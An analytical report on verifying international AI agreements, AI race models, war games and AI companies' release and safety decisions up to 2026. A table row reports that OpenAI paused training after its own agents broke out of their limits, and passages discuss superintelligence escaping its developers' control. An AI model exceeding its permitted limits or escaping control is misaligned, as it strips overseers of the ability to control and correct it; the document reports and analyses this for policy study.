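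Koopmanschap and Barten tried to use ownership records to set an upper limit on the number of AI chips in deliberately hidden sites. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That limit is very loose, because a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000. It is also believable, because Epoch estimates that compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025.

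Whether a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would matter depends on what the treaty bans. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s do about 3.4 × 10²³ calculations a day. A training run on them would pass the strictest limit in three days and a limit of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations on only 2,048 chips, so a model like V3 could be trained at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

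### What an unsuccessful search proves

Governments have other ways to search without the suspected state's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list informants, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence as well as satellites and other remote sensing. They expect each method to miss some violations but hope a combination will catch most.

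Combining methods could raise the chance of finding a rival's secret site. Suppose, as an illustration, that satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding it, informants 30 percent and financial records 20 percent. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one finds it is 72 percent.

Suppose also that analysts initially saw a 10 percent chance that the rival had a secret project. In 1,000 such cases, 100 rivals would have a project and the search would miss 28 of them. The other 900 would have nothing to find. After an empty search, the chance of a secret project is therefore 28 in 928, or 3 percent. (This assumes that the methods never raise false alarms.)

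Real methods tend to fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and electricity records as independent, but a small site is hard to find with either, and a state that hides one sign of a project will probably try to hide the others. Suppose that 40 percent of secret projects are so well hidden that none of the three methods can find them. If each method has the same overall success rate as before, it must do better against the remaining projects, with chances of 83, 50 and 33 percent. The combination still does worse:

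| How the methods fail | Chance of finding a secret project | Chance of a project after an empty search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 72% | 3.0% |
| All three fail on the same 40 percent of projects | 57% | 4.6% |
| Informants and financial records find only what satellites also find | 50% | 5.3% |

Repeating the search next year doesn't help much if the same projects escape for the same reasons.

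The initial suspicion matters even more than the overlap. Analysts who started at 90 percent would still be at 72 percent after the independent search failed. Something like this happened with Iraq. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American agencies based their 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons almost entirely on presumption. The agencies thought Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of direct evidence was no surprise. If analysts start at 90 percent and give the search only a 10 percent chance of success, finding nothing lowers their estimate to 89 percent. Finding nothing will do just as little to reassure someone who believes that China can hide anything.

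### What inspectors would have to check

A search from outside can show that a data centre exists but reveals little about what it computes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how cooperating states could check this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each state would confidentially declare its large clusters and what it runs on them. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres.

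A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build the data centre, and better checks on declarations won't help.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could register chips as they leave the factory and later check random samples at the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also think this would work, noting that three companies make nearly all the fast memory and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors.

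China is the main exception. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100 chips, comes largely from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so a register would need inspectors in Chinese factories. A register of new chips would also miss those already smuggled in, unless their owners declared them or someone found them.

Inspectors could install cameras to check that registered chips stay in place. Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could fake its location.

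Sensors on the chips' power supply could show roughly how much computing a data centre does, and inspectors would compare this with the declared work. But in a large data centre, even a small margin of error can hide a lot of computing. If 50,000 chips run for a year, they provide 438 million chip-hours. With measurements accurate to 5 percent, about 22 million of those could go undeclared without inspectors being sure. DeepSeek reported using only 2.8 million to train V3.

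Taps on the network cables would give more detail. They would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check whether it matched the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder control, limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A slow connection would therefore let a data centre serve users but make large training runs inefficient. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But the later stages of training consist partly of generating and scoring answers, so the limit would probably restrict them less than it would restrict pre-training.

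**Rerunning declared work.** A developer could save copies of its model at regular points during training. Inspectors would pick random intervals between copies, repeat the declared calculations from the earlier copy and check whether the result roughly matched the later one. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, rerunning 60 intervals chosen at random would expose at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time. A developer might be able to forge records that pass this test, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for forgeries. Rerunning cannot detect work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also need the power or network measurements.

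Whistleblowers and interviews could help with every kind of check and need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who expose a government's secret programme face much greater danger than people who expose a bank, so Scher also proposes asylum for informants and their families.

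Larger projects are also harder to keep secret. If each insider had a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 insiders would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and a project with 20 would have an 18 percent chance.

### What states could use today

Most of the technical methods are not ready:

| Method | What it could check | State of development |
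| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Possible now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | All four points | Possible now, but with unknown effectiveness |
| Register of new chips | Whether chips reach declared sites | Factory inspections possible now, but no international system |
| Location reports from chips | Whether chips have moved | Needs chips that resist tampering |
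| Power sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Needs new sensors and better models of normal use |
| Network taps | Declared and undeclared work | Needs suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Rerunning training | Whether declarations are true | Needs computers both sides trust and tests for forgeries |
| Security features inside chips | All four points | Early versions exist, probably not secure enough |

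In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still described the proposals for monitoring known data centres as unfinished in July 2026.

Security features built into chips could give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers cannot fix some hardware faults after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States would also have to trust features designed by Huawei, and China those designed by Nvidia.

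Inspections have the longest record. Mauricio Baker, the RAND paper's lead author, had earlier reviewed the nuclear agreements in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The review found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking three kinds of agreement: bans on spreading nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. However, a violation that nobody discovered would not be in the record, and there were few known attempts to cheat.

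An older, weaker system of nuclear inspections is a better guide to what could go wrong with AI. It concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

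Inspection powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever done so. For ambiguous findings about AI, Baker and colleagues suggest steps that start with a request for an explanation and end with temporary shutdowns or partial penalties. Each step takes time, which could matter a great deal if a secret training run takes only two months.

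### When inspection is itself a threat

Even if all these methods worked, a state might refuse them because of what else the inspectors could learn. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains an advantage in a conflict.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, cheating doesn't pay if:

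[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, G is what the state gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the state loses the agreement's benefits if monitoring catches the effort or if the effort succeeds and becomes known. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

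Suppose that S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5, in arbitrary units. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 38 percent of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance is 30 percent, monitoring must catch at least 76 percent. States therefore need much more intrusive monitoring when cheating can succeed quickly. The need may be greater still for AI, because in this model the other side learns of a success immediately, whereas a state could use a secretly trained AI system for months without telling anyone.

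The inspected state can also safely accept only so much monitoring. The more inspectors learn about its weaknesses, the more tempted the other side is to break the agreement and exploit them. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays within that limit. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of value beyond whether the state was complying, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

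Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

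Under this theory, AI is a hard case. Inspections pose a greater risk when the restricted activity looks like civilian work, can take place at many sites, or shares its buildings with other secrets. All three apply to AI data centres. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments don't want to give up a technology's civilian benefits to limit its military use, and for AI those benefits could be very large.

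The United States and China would have different worries about inspections. Inspectors in an American data centre would be close to the parameters of the world's most capable models. Inspectors in China might learn how well Huawei's chips work, how many smuggled chips the country has and which data centres serve the army. China's government is also generally more secretive, which makes inspections riskier for it in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

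### Ways to reveal less

One proposal is to let inspectors run tests without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster of chips inside a guarded room. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips so that it could trust the results, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. A developer could bring in its model and training records, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out.

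Limiting how much data leaves the inspected side could protect a model's parameters very well. At one kilobyte a day, a one-terabyte model would take more than two million years to smuggle out. But a useful idea about how to train a model might fit on a single page, so the limit would protect it much less. The inspected side would also need to know what kind of information the results contain.

The same distrust applies to sensors and network taps, which either side could try to turn into spying devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use identical, simple designs, publish them, and take random samples apart. The nuclear agreements offer some encouragement, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors visit some of them. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited inspection system and expanding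 it later, much as the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

Another option is to choose limits that need little inspection. A cap on very large data centres would be the closest equivalent to the old limits on warships, because satellites could check much of it. The cap would not show what smaller data centres were doing, or stop anyone from using the permitted ones for military work.

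Better inspection technology may be neither sufficient nor necessary for an agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to try arms control. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may sign lightly monitored agreements, while those that expect deception may take a chance on intrusive ones. If she is right, the political opportunity could come before the inspection technology is ready.

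### Smaller targets

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so inspectors have to find ever smaller sites. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100e today and the requirement falls by two thirds each year. It would be about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. By then, even an unconcealed site could be too small for satellites to find reliably. More efficient chips would make the problem worse, since the same compute would need less power and cooling.

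Developers are also learning to train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. But a state that cheats by spreading out a project also creates more sites for inspectors to find. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. They might still not realise that the site was part of a larger project.

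Research is even harder to monitor than training. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could watch a group of that size, but doing so will be less useful if AI systems take over most of the research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard a halt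 would be to verify.

A rival still could not easily overtake the leading laboratories from a hidden site. The largest data centres are growing quickly, and a site with 10,000 H100e would have less than 1 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, while one with 100,000 would have 9 percent. As long as training is not limited, a state that wants to lead has little to gain from a hidden site of this size, and it can do secret work in its large, visible data centres.

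If an agreement stopped everyone from training larger models, a hidden site would only have to exceed the agreed limit, so it could be far smaller than today's largest data centres. Inspectors would have to find even smaller sites if the limit were stricter. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before many others can build equally capable ones.

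## Race models and war games

An agreement that opened both countries' data centres to inspectors would give each government a better idea of how far ahead or behind it was. The missile gap suggests that this would be an improvement, since the United States armed against a Soviet lead that did not exist. But in the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, teams that know more about each other's capabilities often take more risks.

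### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

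A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if:

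(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, and s cannot be more than 1, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff if the leader wins is already 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster rises to 70 percent.

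These leads are measured in capability, not months, and one unit is what a team gives up by taking full precautions instead of none. If full precautions would delay a laboratory by a year, a six-month lead is 0.5, and at an enmity of 1 the laboratory would go only halfway to full safety. If they would delay it by three months, the same lead is 2, and the laboratory could take all of them. An American lead of six to eight months could therefore be ample or much too small, because nobody knows how long full precautions would delay a laboratory.

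### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everything. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of a disaster with two teams:

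| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only make its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013, arguing that teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption is hard to apply to today's laboratories, which know their own models well.

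The comparison between the other two columns is more relevant to intelligence and inspections. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, and it can then win only if its rival is also weak. When µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance that both teams are weak enough to cut corners is 4 percent. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners whenever the follower is close behind, however capable they both are, and the chance of that is 19 percent.

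Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they write in the abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. In the top row of the table, a race in which each team knows both teams' capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own. They point out themselves that this can happen when enmity and µ are both low.

Extra competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 10 and full information, five teams have a 22 percent chance of disaster, compared with 10 percent for two. But if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak at once. A model of two countries can also mislead, because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and the closest competitor of a leading American laboratory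 is usually another American laboratory. Better information about China might therefore change the leading laboratory's choices very little.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

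1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning. If m is 10, the same lead gives 73 percent, and if m is 50, more than 99 percent. As m grows without limit, the full-information result approaches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues found.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that luck can reverse the effect of information. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, full information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Below that, states that discover a large gap compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm from states discovering that they are close. Even in a very decisive race, full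 information need not add much danger. For the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 percent with either kind of information.

It isn't obvious which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to find an idea that works. Training a larger model by known methods looks like a high-m race, which would make full information more dangerous, while a race to find a new method would look more like a low-m one.

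They also considered the case where the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both sides run risky tests during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. If states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 1 and both sides' safety counts equally, each may choose only half as much safety. This version seems to fit AI better, since a trailing laboratory's model can also cause harm.

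The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use support their argument less well than the mathematics does. They argue that Khrushchev boasted about his missiles to discourage the United States, which instead hurried to build its own and had 40 by 1961. Credible information might well have prevented much of that build-up. But the model is about cutting corners on safety, and a large number of missiles doesn't show that anyone built them carelessly. They also chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

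### When the laggard gambles

Both models have one round, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait. In each period, a state may deploy a powerful version of the technology that it doesn't fully understand, deploy a weaker but safer version, or hold back in the hope of learning more, at the risk that its rival deploys first.

A simplified version shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. Losing costs it e and a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. Deploying is worthwhile if:

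0.2 + 0.4e < e, which means that e is greater than one third

If the chance of winning were only 5 percent, enmity would have to be above 0.8. A laggard far behind is therefore more likely to give up, while one with a reasonable chance of winning may take the risk. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better.

Stafford and colleagues found that, for this reason, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. This happens when enmity is high and even the laggard's less advanced technology has a good chance of working. With less enmity or a weaker laggard, the danger increases as the laggard catches up, because it deploys nothing until then.

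Safety research can also backfire in their model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys it while one state is behind the other. A discovery that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make both deploy it and could raise the total risk. At higher enmity, they might deploy it even at 21 percent, and making it safer would then reduce the risk.

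The claim that information about rivals is dangerous depends on enmity being strong, capability mattering a lot and luck mattering very little. If luck matters more, or if enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If states can wait until they understand the technology better, learning that a rival is close behind may make them more patient.

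### What a wrong estimate does

Governments usually have only an estimate of a rival's position, which could be wrong, and none of these models covers that case directly. The two-team formula can show roughly the effect of an error. In the earlier example, with a true lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader should choose a safety of 0.5. If the leader thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.17, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent.

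If the leader thinks its lead is 0.6, it takes full precautions. A follower that knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just below 0.7, so the leader loses the race but the chance of a disaster falls to about 30 percent. With these numbers, the leader's payoff is higher if it overestimates its lead (0.28) than if it underestimates it (0.17). At an enmity of 1, the rival's victory is worth nothing to the leader, so underestimating the lead is better for it. Leaders who see defeat as equal to catastrophe therefore have a reason to believe the most alarming estimate, even though acting on it makes a catastrophe more likely.

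### The security dilemma

The models above assume enmity, but a race can also create it. In a security dilemma, a state acts to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off than if neither had acted. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

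AI fits the second condition well, since the same chips can be used to defend networks, plan attacks or answer customers' questions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* states, "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." If the United States builds data centres as insurance against a Chinese breakthrough, for example, China can see the added compute but not the purpose behind it.

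Better information could help here in a way that the race models leave out. Those models deal with information about capability. In a security dilemma, each side mainly needs to know what the other intends, and whether it would hold back if it could be sure that its rival would too. Whether such assurance would be enough depends on what each side hopes to gain from racing alone. These illustrative payoffs are for one state:

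| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
| State races, if winning alone is attractive | 4 | 2 |
| State races, if winning alone is dangerous for the winner too | 2.5 | 2 |

If winning alone is worth 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so even perfect knowledge that the rival will hold back doesn't help. Some outside penalty or reward would have to change the payoffs. If winning alone is worth only 2.5, racing is better only against a rival that races. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if:

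3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which means that p is greater than two thirds

Inspections that raised a government's confidence from 50 to 70 percent would then change its decision.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is this kind of trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that this assumption is also a reason not to race. If it is true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. A system that powerful could also escape its developers' control, or give whoever commands it enough power to undermine democracy at home.

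The argument is strongest against people who believe both that AI will be decisive and that it will be hard to control. A government that thinks its own engineers can keep control will still value winning at about 4. Even if only one government thinks this way, the other will expect a race and have to prepare for one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also starts from the prisoner's dilemma and rejects it. They argue that advocates of racing underestimate the risks and overestimate the gains, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The last point is the hardest to establish. If China would build at full speed whatever the United States did, the United States would gain less from restraint. China's plans and spending don't settle whether it would, because they show what China did while the United States was already racing.

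A race may also reduce the evidence that could settle such questions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. It also warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those projects could have competed at the frontier, so the number probably exaggerates the problem.

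### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a more confrontational proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the military contractor Scale AI at the time. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage, and that if every power expects this, none will seek such an advantage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

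The threatened state would start with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then have insiders quietly damage a training run, launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow more transparency, to make a crisis less likely to become a war. They opposed a secret American crash programme partly because they expected China to notice it and respond.

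The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under this proposal it must rely on intelligence to act before its rival succeeds. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the nuclear analogy soon after the proposal appeared.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that intelligence. Suppose a state rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from a sabotage attack, including retaliation, at 20. If sabotage is certain to work, the state should attack once it thinks the rival's project has a 20 percent chance of bringing dominance. If its estimates are accurate on average, four out of five attacks made at that threshold would hit projects that would never have brought dominance. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold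 rises to 40 percent, so a rival can pursue a project with a higher chance of bringing dominance before the state has reason to attack.

Jason Ross Arnold called the difficulty of judging a rival's progress an "observability problem" in the online journal AI Frontiers in 2025. States can find large data centres more easily than they can learn how close the work inside them is to success. AI also tends to improve in many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment when a rival succeeds. By the time a state is sure, the developer could have copied the finished model to other sites, and bombing the data centre would destroy the computers but not the model.

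The United States and China would also be unequally exposed, because American data centres are easier to study from outside. More transparency would reduce that inequality, but information that helps a state judge a rival's project also helps it choose what to attack, so governments that already fear what inspectors might learn would have more reason to keep them out.

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because a government might give up a bid for dominance if it can't rule out sabotage. That is plausible for a government with something to lose and time to wait. But the threat of sabotage would matter most when a government thinks its rival is about to win, and the argument is less plausible in that case.

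### Games with human players

Formal models assume that players calculate correctly, but people under pressure may not, so researchers also watch people play out a race. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research priorities, partly in secret, and facilitators decide what happens as AI becomes more powerful.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between teams destabilised the game world, and the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

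These patterns agree with much of the theory, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The game's designers knew the theory, and they decided what research leads to, what theft can achieve and how dangerous advanced AI is. If the rules make uncontrolled AI likely after a hurried race, players will find that hurried races are dangerous. The facilitators were also recalling games they had run themselves. Forty-three games are enough to show that a kind of failure can happen in several different groups, but not how often it would happen among real governments.

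A 2025 RAND exercise, part of a series called Infinite Potential, dealt more directly with uncertainty about an opponent. Players acted as senior American officials who had to respond to a major cyberattack before they knew whether it came from a foreign government or from AI systems that nobody controlled. Threatening retaliation might work against a government but would be useless against uncontrolled AI, and blaming the wrong country could start a conflict with a state whose help the United States needed.

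A simple experiment with fixed rules gives researchers cleaner evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's risk-taking could provoke the other's. The researchers reproduced these patterns with a model that used only a few simple strategies, and concluded that attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices.

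The result supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but it doesn't show which race model is right, because in all three the side that is behind can have reason to take more risks. The players could also respond to their opponent's previous choice, whereas a government may not learn for years that a foreign laboratory skipped a safety test.

Players differ from governments in more obvious ways. Nobody dies if a player causes a disaster, and a player can reverse a policy in a minute, while a president has to deal with ministries, companies and voters. A game also covers years in an afternoon, and people who sign up for a game about an AI race expect a race. Some differences could make players more reckless than officials, but others could make them more cooperative, because it is easier to trust a person across the table than a foreign government.

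Games are more useful for finding problems planners have overlooked, such as an agreement that doesn't cover stolen models. They could also test the disagreement over information more directly than they have so far. Organisers could give half the groups an accurate estimate of the rival's progress and the other half a vague or exaggerated one, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each half cuts corners on safety.

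## What AI companies did about release and safety

The race models predict that a developer with a close rival will often take fewer precautions. Since January 2025, companies have made enough decisions about release and safety to compare with that prediction. A company may not give its real reasons, so the last column of this table also takes timing and other possible motives into account:

| Date | Decision | Reason given at the time | Best explanation |
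| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January and February 2025 | OpenAI promised faster releases and showed users more of its models' reasoning | Competition from DeepSeek's R1 | Foreign rival |
| February 2025 | Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about a week | Possible help with biological weapons | Safety concern |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a risky system without them | The rival would already have changed the risk | Rivals in general |
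| August 2025 | OpenAI released open-weight models | Wider access, and an American base for others to build on | Mainly foreign rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Pausing alone would not help | Mainly domestic rivals |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic held back Claude Mythos | Its hacking ability | Safety concern, perhaps also a shortage of chips |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Its own agents had broken out of their limits | Its own incidents |
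| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety standards | Test results and public scrutiny |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Safety concern, including fear of theft |

### American answers to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but there is little sign that R1 brought the date forward, since Altman had said in December that the model would come out around then. R1 more clearly affected how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. OpenAI began to show more in February, and Altman credited R1 for the change.

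Altman also wrote on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019, but it has kept its strongest models closed. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. Chinese competition is the most likely reason for the release, though many customers also wanted models they could run on their own machines, and Meta had been supplying those before DeepSeek became famous.

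Altman postponed the open-weight release twice. The second delay was for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI also retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" risk threshold in its safety framework. Its argument that the release was safe also relied on a comparison with open-weight models already available, several of them Chinese, which found that the retrained model was at most slightly more capable in biology.

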